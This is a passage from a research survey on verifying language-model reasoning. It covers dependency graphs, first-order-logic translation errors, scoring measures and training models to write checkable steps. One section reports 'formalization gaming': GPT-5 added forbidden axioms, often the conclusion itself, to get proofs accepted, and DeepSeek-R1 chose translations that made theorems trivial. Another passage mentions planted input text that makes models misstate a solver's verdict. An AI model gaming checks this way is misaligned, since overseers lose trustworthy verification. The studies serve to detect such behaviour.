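When the settings were scored separately, GPT-5 was nearly perfect at linking given steps but worse than Llama 70B at answering the sub-questions. A single score would not show this difference. A graph can therefore link its steps correctly even when the answers in those steps are wrong.

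The sample output in the prompt also made a big difference. The original sample did not connect anything to the final question, and Llama 8B often copied this omission. With a better sample, the share of its graphs in which every link was right rose from 38.7% to 79.1%. Llama 8B also labels links for CoT2Graph, where it has the easier task of comparing two steps at a time.

Llama 70B's most common mistake in the first setting was to replace a correct link with a shortcut. In the train example, this would mean linking step 1 to step 6 and leaving out the link from step 3. The graph would still be connected and free of cycles, but step 3 would look unused.

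Such mistakes can affect anything that relies on the graph. Liu, Fu and Wu tested a method that answers a question by passing probabilities along the links. On 446 questions, Llama 70B's links formed a valid graph but differed from the correct one, so checking only that the graph was well formed would have missed the errors. Using Llama's links instead of the correct ones lowered the F1 score of the answers from 0.657 to 0.599.

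These graphs are much smaller than those of long rationales, and the models built them from questions rather than extracting them from existing reasoning. Larger graphs seem harder to build accurately. When building whole graphs, Llama 70B recovered 78% of the links for questions that needed two steps, but only 34% for those that needed four. The scores in this setting also depend on how strictly a program matches the model's sub-questions to the reference ones. Raising the required similarity from 0.75 to 0.95 lowered the average share of matched steps from 91% to 50%, but barely changed the ranking of the models.

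### From a pattern to a fault

The graph's structure can predict a wrong answer without revealing which step is wrong. Hard questions probably lead to longer rationales, more steps that combine results, and more wrong answers, so an overloaded synthesis step might be a sign of a hard question rather than a mistake. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gain from choosing among five answers to the same question, so the structure must also contain other information. But the network still scores only the whole rationale, not each step.

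Estimates of which steps matter most don't solve this problem, because they describe the network that makes the prediction, not the model that wrote the rationale. Banfi and colleagues state that the pattern doesn't show that those steps caused the error. In the train example, step 6 has the most incoming links, but it combines its two inputs correctly. The error is in step 4, which has no incoming links.

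Banfi and colleagues tested this more directly by training a network to classify individual steps from the graph. It correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps, but only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had judged wrong. Redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, which the graph records, but the graph leaves out the content that determines whether a step's calculation or claim is correct.

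Other properties of the graph don't even predict the answer reliably. Liu, Zhang and Lei measure how far a model's reliance on its earlier steps matches the links. For each step, they hide all the earlier steps outside its support and measure how much the model's predictions of the next word change (D₁). They then hide the support too and measure the further change (D₂). The unfaithfulness of the step is

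D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

For step 6, D₁ is the effect of hiding steps 1, 2 and 4, and D₂ is the further effect of hiding steps 3 and 5. A high score suggests that the model used earlier text in ways the written argument doesn't account for. Across several models and datasets, whether the answer was right had no consistent relationship with this score or with the share of the model's reliance that fell on steps off the path to the answer.

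Off-path steps seem mostly unnecessary for the answer once the model has written them. When Liu, Zhang and Lei removed them and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. A mistake in such a step is therefore less urgent than one on the path.

To confirm that a step on the path caused a wrong answer, a checker has to examine the step's content, correct it, and redo the steps that depend on it. If step 4 is corrected so that the train makes up no time, step 5 gives a delay of 20 minutes and step 6 gives the right arrival time of 12:20.

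## How translations go wrong and how the errors are measured

A logical translation, unlike a dependency graph, replaces the model's words with a formula, and the solver checks only the formula. If the translation is wrong, the solver may reject a sound step (a false alarm) or accept a faulty one (a false pass).

### Kinds of error and the verdicts they cause

| Kind of error | Sentence | Wrong formula | Result |
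|---|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | Every member may vote. | ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x) | No verdict, or a false alarm if the system counts this as a failure |
| Two names for one predicate | Ana belongs to the club. | InClub(ana), though the rule about voting uses Member | False alarm: rejects "so Ana may vote" |
| Reversed conditional | Only members may vote. | ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x)) | False pass: accepts "Ana is a member, so she may vote" |
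| Wrong quantifier scope | Each member voted for a candidate of their own choice. | ∃y (Candidate(y) ∧ ∀x (Member(x) → VotedFor(x, y))) | False pass: accepts "so one candidate got every member's vote" |
| Lost implicit information | Block B is a cube, so it is not a tetrahedron. | Cube(b), then ¬Tet(b), with no rule that the shapes exclude each other | False alarm: rejects the conclusion |
| Content the logic can't express | Members usually vote. | ∀x (Member(x) → Votes(x)) | False pass: accepts "Ana is a member, so she voted" |
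| Formula bent towards a verdict | The United States won the most medals in Tokyo. | MostMedals(us, lastOlympics) | False pass: accepts a conclusion about the last Olympics, although no premise says that they were in Tokyo |

Whether a translation error leads to a false alarm or a false pass often depends on whether the formula claims more or less than the sentence. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) calls these errors overstating and understating. An overstated premise lets more conclusions follow, so an entailment test can produce false passes. An overstated step is harder to prove, so the same test can produce false alarms. Understating has the opposite effects.

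The scope error in the table makes the translation claim more than the original sentence. The solver would accept a faulty conclusion if the translation were used as a premise, and would reject the true statement that each member voted for someone if the translation were a step to prove. The reversed conditional is neither stronger nor weaker than the original, so it can cause both kinds of mistake. The solver would accept the bad inference about Ana and reject the good inference "Ben may vote, so he is a member".

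Using two names for one predicate mostly causes false alarms, but it can also hide a contradiction. If one sentence becomes ¬Member(ben) and a later one becomes InClub(ben), the solver finds no conflict. The opposite mistake, using one name for two different things, tends to cause false passes.

Translating an obligation as a statement of fact can make a solver accept invalid inferences and report contradictions that aren't in the text. If "Members must pay a fee" becomes ∀x (Member(x) → PaysFee(x)), the solver will accept "Ben is a member, so he has paid". If the text says that Ben is a member who has not paid, the solver will report a contradiction, although Ben has only broken a rule. A translator can use a predicate such as MustPay instead, but the solver will treat it as an arbitrary label unless someone adds rules about what obligations imply. When VeriCoT marks a statement "untranslatable",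 it avoids a misleading formula, but the rationale fails the check.

### Sentences with more than one correct formula

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. The formulas for these two readings differ in the order of their quantifiers, and both are legitimate translations. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

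Even a sentence with one clear meaning leaves a choice of vocabulary. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, discuss three ways to formalize "Every student passed some exam":

- Passed(x, y) relates a student to an exam.
- PassedSomeExam(x) puts the exam inside the predicate.
- Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g) says that the student got a sufficient grade in the exam.

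The second version is adequate until another sentence mentions a particular exam, which its vocabulary has no symbol for. Neither of the first two versions can express a grade. The survey therefore treats a formula as right or wrong only relative to a vocabulary, the intended meaning of each symbol, and any background rules, such as "no cube is a tetrahedron." A checker that translates one step at a time has to choose the vocabulary before processing later steps, which may require other symbols.

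### How often models mistranslate

Early measurements differed. The paper that introduced FOLIO estimated GPT-4's accuracy at about 52% when given no examples, while the paper that introduced MALLS, another collection, reported a score of around 80% for the same model. The two papers used different sentences and measures.

Several of the survey's researchers had earlier run a more controlled test. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) tested only how well models write formulas, not how well they choose the vocabulary. Each model received a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings. The solver Z3 then checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula by searching for a situation that makes one true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

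The sentences came from FOLIO and from Grade Grinder, a collection of logic exercises about scenes of blocks. These are the percentages of translations equivalent to the reference, averaged over five runs:

| Source | Sentences | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Grinder | 159 | 84 | 94 | 84 | 85 |
| FOLIO | 1,565 | 73 | 80 | 72 | 74 |

Brunello and colleagues suspect that FOLIO's lower scores come largely from errors in its references. Olausson and colleagues, who built the translation system LINC in 2023, had found errors in about 11% of FOLIO's validation set. If the same share of these references is wrong, a perfect translator would score only about 89%. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But the test leaves out mistakes in choosing the vocabulary, which a checker of free text usually has to choose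 for itself.

Suo and Emami had GPT-4.1 translate 150 FOLIO sentences with and without a supplied vocabulary, and Qwen2.5-7B translate them without one. Among the 434 readable outputs, they confirmed 29 errors (6.7%), of which 14 concerned the vocabulary. An expert reviewed only the outputs that a language model had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. Expert review also lowers the rate because a reviewer can accept a good translation that differs from the reference. When the models chose their own vocabulary, 71 to 78% of their translations used different predicates from the reference.

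The type of error changes with the size of the model. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared models that reason in prose with models that pass formulas to a solver. They found that small models mainly failed to write valid formulas, while larger ones wrote valid formulas that sometimes had the wrong meaning. When a formula was invalid, the researchers used a random guess as the answer, so a model that wrote only invalid formulas would still score about 33% on questions with three possible answers.

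### What the measures test

Suo and Emami give an example that separates the common measures. FOLIO translates "Holding companies hold several companies" as

∀x (HC(x) → ∃y (C(y) ∧ H(x, y))).

This reference is itself slightly too weak, because it says "at least one" instead of "several". A wrong translation says that every holding company holds *every* company:

∀x (HC(x) → ∀y (C(y) → H(x, y))).

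BLEU, which counts shared sequences of symbols, gives the wrong formula 0.76 out of 1. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the text, gives it 0.87, and Smatch++, which compares the formulas as graphs, gives it 0.94. All three scores are high because the formulas look alike.

MALLS's score removes the quantifiers and then compares truth tables. The formulas become HC → (C ∧ H) and HC → (C → H), which agree in six of the eight combinations of true and false, for a score of 0.75. Removing quantifiers can hide an error completely. Brunello and colleagues point out that two formulas get a perfect score if they differ only in whether they use ∀ or ∃.

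Logical equivalence correctly scores this translation 0, but it doesn't measure how serious the error is or show where it lies. The score is also reliable only if the reference is correct, captures the intended reading and uses the same vocabulary as the translation.

| Measure | Can accept a wrong formula if | Can reject a right formula if | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | its syntax is valid | the solver doesn't support its notation | only the formula |
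| Gives the right final verdict | its mistake doesn't affect the verdict | another formula in the problem is wrong | the right verdict |
| Resembles a reference | it looks similar | it expresses the same meaning differently | a reference |
| Is equivalent to a reference | the reference has the same mistake | the reference is wrong or uses another reading or vocabulary | a reference with matching symbols |

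Metrics that score resemblance can even rank errors in the wrong order. In a test with deliberately damaged formulas, Suo and Emami found that BLEU, BERTScore and Smatch++ gave higher average scores to badly damaged formulas than to ones that had lost only part of their content. Turning ∀ into ∃ is a serious error that changes only one symbol, whereas leaving out a minor condition removes several. BLEU also gave an average of only 0.485 to correct formulas that a program had rewritten in another notation.

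Suo and Emami's own measure, SIV, asks a theorem prover a series of questions. Some of the statements follow from the reference, so the translation should entail them. Others claim too much or contradict the reference, so the translation should not entail them. If the translation entails t of the p statements it should entail and w of those it shouldn't, its score is

2t / (t + p + w).

For "Every car has a black, round wheel", a translation that leaves out "black" entails three of the five required statements and none of the forbidden ones, so it scores 6/8 = 0.75. Both missing statements mention blackness, which shows where the error is. For the holding companies, t = 2, p = 2 and w = 2, so the score is 0.67.

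In the test with damaged formulas, the severity of the error explained 80% of the variation in this score, compared with at most 17% for any other measure. But the score reflects overstatement only if a forbidden statement covers it. One real translation turned "if" into "if and only if" and still scored 1, so the researchers designed another type of question to catch this error.

When a model writes a new rationale, nobody has reference formulas for its steps, and often nobody knows the right verdict. The only measure in the table that still applies is whether the translation runs without error, which is weak evidence that it has the right meaning. Clark and Katz had three small models translate long, deliberately difficult sentences. Of the 3,000 outputs, 1,712 were readable formulas, but only 692 of those (about 40%) matched the reference.

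### Formulas bent towards a verdict

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof can make the proof easier by changing the formulas. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*. They use the term whenever an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended this.

The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. In one design, the model wrote the translation and proof together. One prompt let it choose the verdict. Another told it which verdict to prove but let it report failure. A third added the hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

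Between 87% and 99% of the results compiled in Lean. The researchers found no systematic gaming, and when the models couldn't prove the requested verdict, they usually reported failure. A language model acting as judge rated the translations as faithful for 95 of the 124 wrong True or False verdicts. With the hint, 17 of 49 wrong verdicts involved unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 without it. The hint may have encouraged some gaming, but the numbers are small.

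In the other design, the model first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues analyzed 105 of these cases and found that in 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, it averaged 2.06 attempts in those runs and 1.31 in the others, so it probably added them mainly after failing to find a proof. A program can catch such additions by comparing the formulas before and after the proof.

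That comparison doesn't work for DeepSeek-R1, which almost never changed the formulas. Its errors were already in the first translation. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 correctly translated the premise as a statement about a place, failed to prove the conclusion about an event, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, so the premise and conclusion became the same formula. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

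The judge missed this case and another in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Some of the 95 translations that the judge rated faithful may therefore be unfaithful.

In the Olympic problem, GPT-5's final answer was "Uncertain" even though Lean had accepted its proof, because it did not treat the added axiom as legitimate. Here the model's account was more reliable than the formal result, but the reverse can also happen. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) points out that a solver's guarantee doesn't cover the model's description of the result. In tests of five open models, text planted in the input could make a model repeat the solver's verdict correctly and then state the opposite conclusion. A program can avoid this by producing the conclusion directly from the verdict.

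### Errors over many steps

Suppose a translator gets each step right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The chance that all n steps are right is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.36 for twenty. The given facts also need translating, and if the translator is equally accurate on them, the chance of getting ten steps and six facts all right is 0.44.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some texts are harder than others. Suppose the translator gets 99% of steps right in half of all rationales and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the share of twenty-step rationales with no errors is

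(0.99²⁰ + 0.91²⁰) / 2 = 0.48,

compared with 0.36 under independence. The errors are concentrated in the harder rationales, where only 15% come through intact.

Steps also share predicates, so if the translator misunderstands one when it first appears, every later step that uses it may be wrong in the same way. Such a mistake can be hard to notice because formulas that all repeat it don't conflict with each other. Some errors don't affect the verdict, such as one in a side remark that no later step uses, so a correct verdict is more likely than a perfect translation.

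The number of translations matters less when a system translates only the original problem and leaves all the deduction to a solver. The amount to translate then depends on the number of sentences in the problem, not on the length of the proof. This may help explain why Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that, on problems that required 14 to 17 steps, systems with a solver retained 76.7% of their accuracy, while models that reasoned in prose retained 62.2%. But systems that translate only the problem don't check a model's own rationale.

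### Comparing several translations

One remedy is to translate each sentence several times and take the most common result. If each of three translations is right with probability 0.95 and their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability 0.993. The probability that at least two are right for every one of ten steps is then 0.93. But a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it all three times. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues note that models from different families make different errors, which is a reason to use more than one model.

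LINC took a majority vote over the answers that a theorem prover derived from several translations. According to the survey, this reduced syntax errors, especially with weaker models. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, add a way to discard bad translations before the vote:

1. A language model writes several plans in ordinary language, each listing the objects, the relations and how to express each condition.
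2. It turns each plan into a program for a solver, with up to two rounds of repair if the program doesn't run.
3. The solver finds which answers each program allows.
4. The system discards any program that allows no answer or more than one.
5. The remaining programs vote.

Ni and colleagues compare this with LINC and with Logic-LM, an earlier system that repairs syntax errors but doesn't vote. These are the percentages of right answers with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission puzzles, and on ProofWriter:

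| System | AR-LSAT | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | 19.56 | 79.00 |
| LINC | 37.83 | 98.30 |
| Draft-and-Prune | 78.43 | 98.33 |

The large gain is on AR-LSAT, where each question has several options and exactly one right answer. A translation that allows two options must be wrong, even if nobody knows which option is right. ProofWriter's possible answers are true, false and unknown, so any consistent translation gives exactly one of them, and pruning can remove little besides contradictory translations. LINC was also already close to the maximum score on ProofWriter.

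Checking a step of a rationale is more like solving a ProofWriter problem than an AR-LSAT problem, because the step may or may not follow and no fixed number of steps should pass. A translation that reverses "only members may vote" gives a definite verdict on every claim about Ana, so pruning would not remove it.

### Translating back and using other judges

A system can also translate a formula back into English. Clark and Katz tested a version that then turns the English into a second formula and checks that the two formulas are equivalent. They also tested a language model that judged each formula directly. The table gives the percentage of right formulas that each method accepted, then the percentage of wrong ones that it rejected. Each wrong formula differed from a right one by a single change:

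| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English and back | 90.3, 22.0 | 94.2, 16.0 | 0.9, 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1, 97.8 | 94.6, 98.4 | 98.8, 49.9 |
| FOL-Proof | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

The round-trip test did badly because it starts from the formula and doesn't use the original sentence. Suppose the formula is wrong and means that every member may vote. A good translator will turn it into "Every member may vote" and then back into the same formula, so the wrong formula passes. On the long sentences, errors during the round trip changed almost every formula, so the test rejected nearly all of them.

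Translating the formula back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence, as HERMES does for mathematics, should work better. This can still fail if the model confuses "only" with "every" in both directions, because the wrong formula would then be translated back into the original sentence.

The models in these tests were small, and a stronger judge would probably do better. In the study by Brunello and colleagues, o3-mini picked the right formula from a list of up to nine in 95% of FOLIO cases and nearly all Grade Grinder cases. It did better at this than at writing the formula itself. But the list always contained the right formula, whereas a judge has to decide whether a single formula is right.

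Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, judges a translation without relying on a language model. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules turn these into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. If the grammar or rules can't handle the sentence, the system abstains.

The perfect scores in the table are partly due to how the researchers built the test. For ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, they used only correct formulas that FOL-Proof had already accepted. FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% of all ProofWriter's correct formulas and abstained on the rest. The sentences are also simple or come from templates, and the researchers adapted the rules to each collection. The grammar can allow readings people wouldn't normally intend, such as taking "Some cat is not black" to mean that no cat is black.

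Clark and Katz then let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had approved the translation of every sentence involved. Every answer the program gave was right, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of the PrOntoQA questions and 70.2% of the questions in RuleTaker, a similar collection. When the program used the first translation that ran, without requiring approval, it answered about 90% of the ProofWriter questions, and 85.2% of those answers were right. The low coverage is another effect of compounding, since one unapproved sentence blocks the whole question.

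### Ordering translations by strength

When translations disagree, the most common one isn't necessarily the safest. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, consider the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model might translate "authenticated" in four ways:

- The two computers identify each other with certificates, and the request carries a signed token that authorizes payments.
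- The two computers identify each other with certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
- The two computers identify each other with certificates.
- The request includes any valid credentials.

A solver can arrange these formulas in an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger ones to weaker ones. An overstated rule is safe to enforce because it blocks every violation, though it may also block some legitimate requests. An understated rule is safe to assume because the requirement implies it.

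The system searches for the weakest rule that is safe to enforce, starting from strong rules that meet the requirement and following the arrows to weaker ones. At each arrow, a language model judges only the extra cases that the weaker rule would admit. Moving from the first rule to the third, for example, would admit requests with certificates but no payment token. If the context requires specific authorization for payments, the model should judge that these requests don't meet the requirement, and the search should not follow that arrow.

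The safety guarantee depends on the language model never wrongly accepting a move, because a wrongly accepted move can let violations through. Wrongly rejecting a move leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security requirements for Amazon Web Services, where both work, so these are the developer's own figures. In 20 cases that experts judged, the method never chose an unsafe formula, while a majority vote chose one in 25% of cases. When they asked the same language model about each formula separately, without the graph, the choice was unsafe in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every formula in another 30%.

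Zero failures in 20 cases are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In another 152 cases, a language model flagged suspicious choices, and the researchers confirmed that three were unsafe. They didn't inspect the unflagged choices, so there may have been more unsafe ones.

The same idea could help with rationales. The checker can use the weaker reading of an ambiguous premise and require a proof of the stronger reading of an ambiguous step. This should reduce false passes but increase false alarms.

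### Human review

People can compare a formula with the intended meaning, including context that no program has, but they also make mistakes. Suo and Emami found errors in 16 of the 150 expert-written FOLIO references they examined. People also need clear instructions. People had verified the 1,000 test translations in MALLS, but according to Brunello and colleagues, the verifiers' guidelines allowed a formula for "A turtle has a shell and can swim" that means only that *some* turtle does.

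Reviewers can save effort by looking only at sentences whose translations disagree. Entailment graphs can narrow the review further by producing a formula for exactly the situations that remain undecided. In the payment example, a reviewer might then have to answer only whether a request with valid certificates also needs a payment token.

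## Models made to write reasoning that can be parsed

The alternative to better translators and human reviewers is to have the model write its rationale in a form that needs little translation. PrOntoQA's solved examples and the scratchpads in *Faith and Fate* did this by giving models a layout to copy. In newer systems, the format ranges from English sentences sorted into three parts to graphs that a program can run, and most of these systems also train the model on a checker's verdicts.

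### LogicTrack: English sentences in three parts

*LogicTrack* lets the model write in English but requires each step to have three parts. The *context* lists the given facts and earlier conclusions that the step uses, the *explanation* states any background assumption, and the *conclusion* is the new claim. GPT-4o-mini translates the parts, and Z3 tests for entailment. The step then receives a score:

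score = λF + (1 − λ)V

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. F is 1 if the context comes from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable and the premises don't contradict each other. Otherwise F is 0. V is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion and 0 if they contradict it or if no translation runs. In all other cases V is α, a constant between 0 and 1.

This partial credit is meant for steps that may be right but that the solver can't settle. By elimination, it also goes to steps the solver can show don't follow, such as the reversed rule about library cards.

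To pass, a step must score at least 0.8, and the average so far must be at least 0.5. If λ and α were both 0.5, an undecided step with good premises would score 0.75 and fail, but raising α to 0.6 would bring its score to 0.8, enough to pass. When a step fails, the model receives the reason and rewrites the rationale from that point. After two failed retries, LogicTrack keeps the best attempt, so a finished rationale can still contain steps that failed.

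These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, in percent:

| Dataset | Unverified steps, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 75.6 → 27.8 | 79.3 → 77.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 64.3 → 46.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| LogiQA | 63.1 → 68.6 | 62.5 → 65.9 |
| SARA | 55.0 → 68.4 | 77.9 → 77.2 |

The "before" runs already used the three-part format, so the table shows only the effect of checking and rewriting. On FOLIO, the share of unverified steps fell by almost two thirds, while accuracy fell by what appears to be two questions out of 116. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions that test logic, the share of unverified steps and accuracy both rose. For GPT-4o-mini, both fell on LogiQA, with unverified steps going from 46.3% to 16.1% and accuracy from 61.9% to 54.5%. Averaged across all eight datasets, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell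 and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%.

The 64% of Gemini's PrOntoQA steps that were unverified were probably not all bad inferences, since it answered 99 of 100 questions correctly. Translation errors are also an unlikely cause, because the sentences are among the easiest to translate and only 11.2% of GPT-5-nano's steps were unverified with the same translator. Gemini probably filled in the three parts in a way that didn't suit the checker, for example by leaving a needed rule out of the context. The measure can also count missing text as a failure, as when Qwen2.5-7B answered the QASC questions without writing any steps and was scored as 100% unverified. A fall in unverified steps may therefore mean better reasoning, more complete lists of premises, or both.

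The researchers also trained small models on about 6,000 rationales, many of which contained a rejected step, a special marker for going back, and a corrected step. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without a solver rose from 55.1% to 68.1%, perhaps partly because most of the training problems came from the same collections as the test. But the share of its steps that were unverified did not fall. As a simple average over the eight datasets, it was 41.5% before training and 43.2% after.

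### Formulas written after free reasoning

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, had the model write the formulas itself. It first reasons freely in English, then writes a list of steps in JSON, a standard data format. Each step has an identifier, fewer than five dependencies, a conclusion in Lean's notation and the name of a logical rule. In one example, a step uses the premises that Hattie has moral courage and that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles:

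| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | s1 |
| Dependencies | h₃, h₄ |
| Conclusion | stands_up_for_principles Hattie |
| Rule | universal instantiation and modus ponens |

A program tests whether the dependencies entail the conclusion, but not whether the named rule is the right one. The problem supplies its premises and possible answers as formulas, so the model doesn't have to translate them.

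The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems. A response earned 1 if the answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was right but a step failed, 0.1 if the answer was wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only, and again with a requirement to write complete Lean proofs. The table gives percentages of all responses. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound:

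| What the model learned to write | Hard: right answer | Hard: right and sound | Extra hard: right answer | Extra hard: right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| Structured steps | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

The structured steps made little difference to accuracy on the hard problems but more than tripled the share of sound rationales. In one typical error, the model trained only on answers treated "not self-centered" as meaning "selfless", although the problem gave no such rule. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found them correct or slightly too strict. Requiring complete Lean proofs worked badly because few proofs compiled, and those that did were mostly a single general-purpose command that had little to do with the model's reasoning.

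The method also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After training on puzzles with three to seven people, the model gave a right answer with sound reasoning in 80.9% of puzzles with eight people, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on answers alone.

### Checking the rule and the route to the answer

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, used almost the same format in a system called Proof-R1 but rewarded each step separately. To earn full marks, a step must meet four conditions:

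1. It has the required fields.
2. It follows from its dependencies, which must be premises or steps that have already passed.
3. It correctly applies the rule it names.
4. It adds something, so it can't repeat a conclusion, restate a dependency or be true in every situation.

A program also traces the dependencies back from the final answer, and only the steps it reaches share the reward for a right answer. A valid detour, such as InstructGPT's steps past "dumpus", would get none of that reward.

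The researchers compared this with their own version of Chen and colleagues' method, whose code was not public. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA:

| Reward | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 47.3 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 59.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| Proof-R1 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 41.2 |

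Before training, 67.6% of the model's steps followed from their dependencies, and 18.9% also fitted the named rule. Proof-R1 therefore increased the share of valid inferences only slightly, and mostly improved how correctly the model applied and named the rules. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, also improved on problems from sources other than its training data. After training on ProverQA, the share of its steps on ProofWriter that were valid rose from 77.1% to 97.6%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 80.9% to 94.9%.

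The comparison doesn't show which reward is better. On hard problems, Chen and colleagues' method reached 93.0% accuracy in their own paper but only 38.6% in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Training for answers alone also scored much lower there, at 23.5% compared with 91.3%, so the reward is probably not the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 8 problems instead of 64, for a similar number of updates, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

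The checks slowed training only slightly, from 2.64 hours per 100 updates with the answer-only reward to 2.73. The trained model's responses were no longer than before.

### Graphs that a program can run

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the prose altogether. The model writes a computation graph as a list of nodes. Each node holds either a number or an operation with the names of its inputs. A correct graph for Janet's ducks would contain:

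- eggs = 16, eaten = 3, baked = 4, price = 2
- remaining = eggs − eaten
- sold = remaining − baked
- income = sold × price

A program runs the graph and takes the value of the last node, 18, as the answer. This prevents arithmetic errors but not a wrong plan like LLaMA-2's. Plans with wrong operations or formulas accounted for 72% to 87% of the trained models' failures on school word problems.

The researchers trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The models first imitated example graphs, which GPT-4o had written for the arithmetic tasks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded valid graphs that gave the right answer and shared values with the example. For proofs, where nodes are statements instead of numbers, the reward depended on using the right facts and links. These are the average scores out of 100:

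| Task | Free text, imitation | Free text, reinforcement | Graph, imitation | Graph, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (word problems with redefined operators) | 24 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 49 | 32 | 47 | 59 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | 61 | 14 | 19 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| ProofWriter | 48 | 10 | 48 | 61 |

The graphs did best on four of the five tasks, but the scoring on the two proof tasks favors them. A response earned a point on those tasks only if it matched the reference proof exactly, while the free-text reinforcement learning rewarded only the answer and its format. iGSM is a better comparison because only the answer is scored. Graphs were also shorter on iGSM, where Qwen3-4B wrote 233 tokens per problem, compared with 1,423 for free text with reinforcement learning.

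On MATH, the models did far worse when they wrote graphs than when they wrote free text. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems before and could recall solutions in prose. They found signs of this in all four models. The format probably also contributed. Competition problems often require algebra or trying several ideas to find out what to calculate, and a model that must start with a graph of additions and multiplications has nowhere to write that work.

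### What the format itself costs

Several studies have measured the effect of output formats separately from that of a checker. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Without software to enforce the format, the six open models lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points compared with free text. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average. For the open models, most of the loss came from asking for a format, and letting them reason freely before formatting the answer recovered most of it.

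*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced the loss in accuracy to the opposite cause, enforcing the format rather than requesting it. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON lowered accuracy only a little, but forcing every token to fit a JSON grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were easier than most of those in the other study, which may be why the request did less harm. In both studies, the size of the loss depended heavily on the model.

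Accuracy falls most when the format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell to 10% when it had to put its response into the arguments of a function call. It scored 34% when it was only asked to follow a demanding JSON format. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that training on natural language taught the basic patterns of logical reasoning better than training on symbols did.

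The model reasons in English before it writes any formulas, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues' format didn't reduce accuracy. But the model may already have its answer by the time it starts writing the part that the program checks.

### Does the answer come from the structure?

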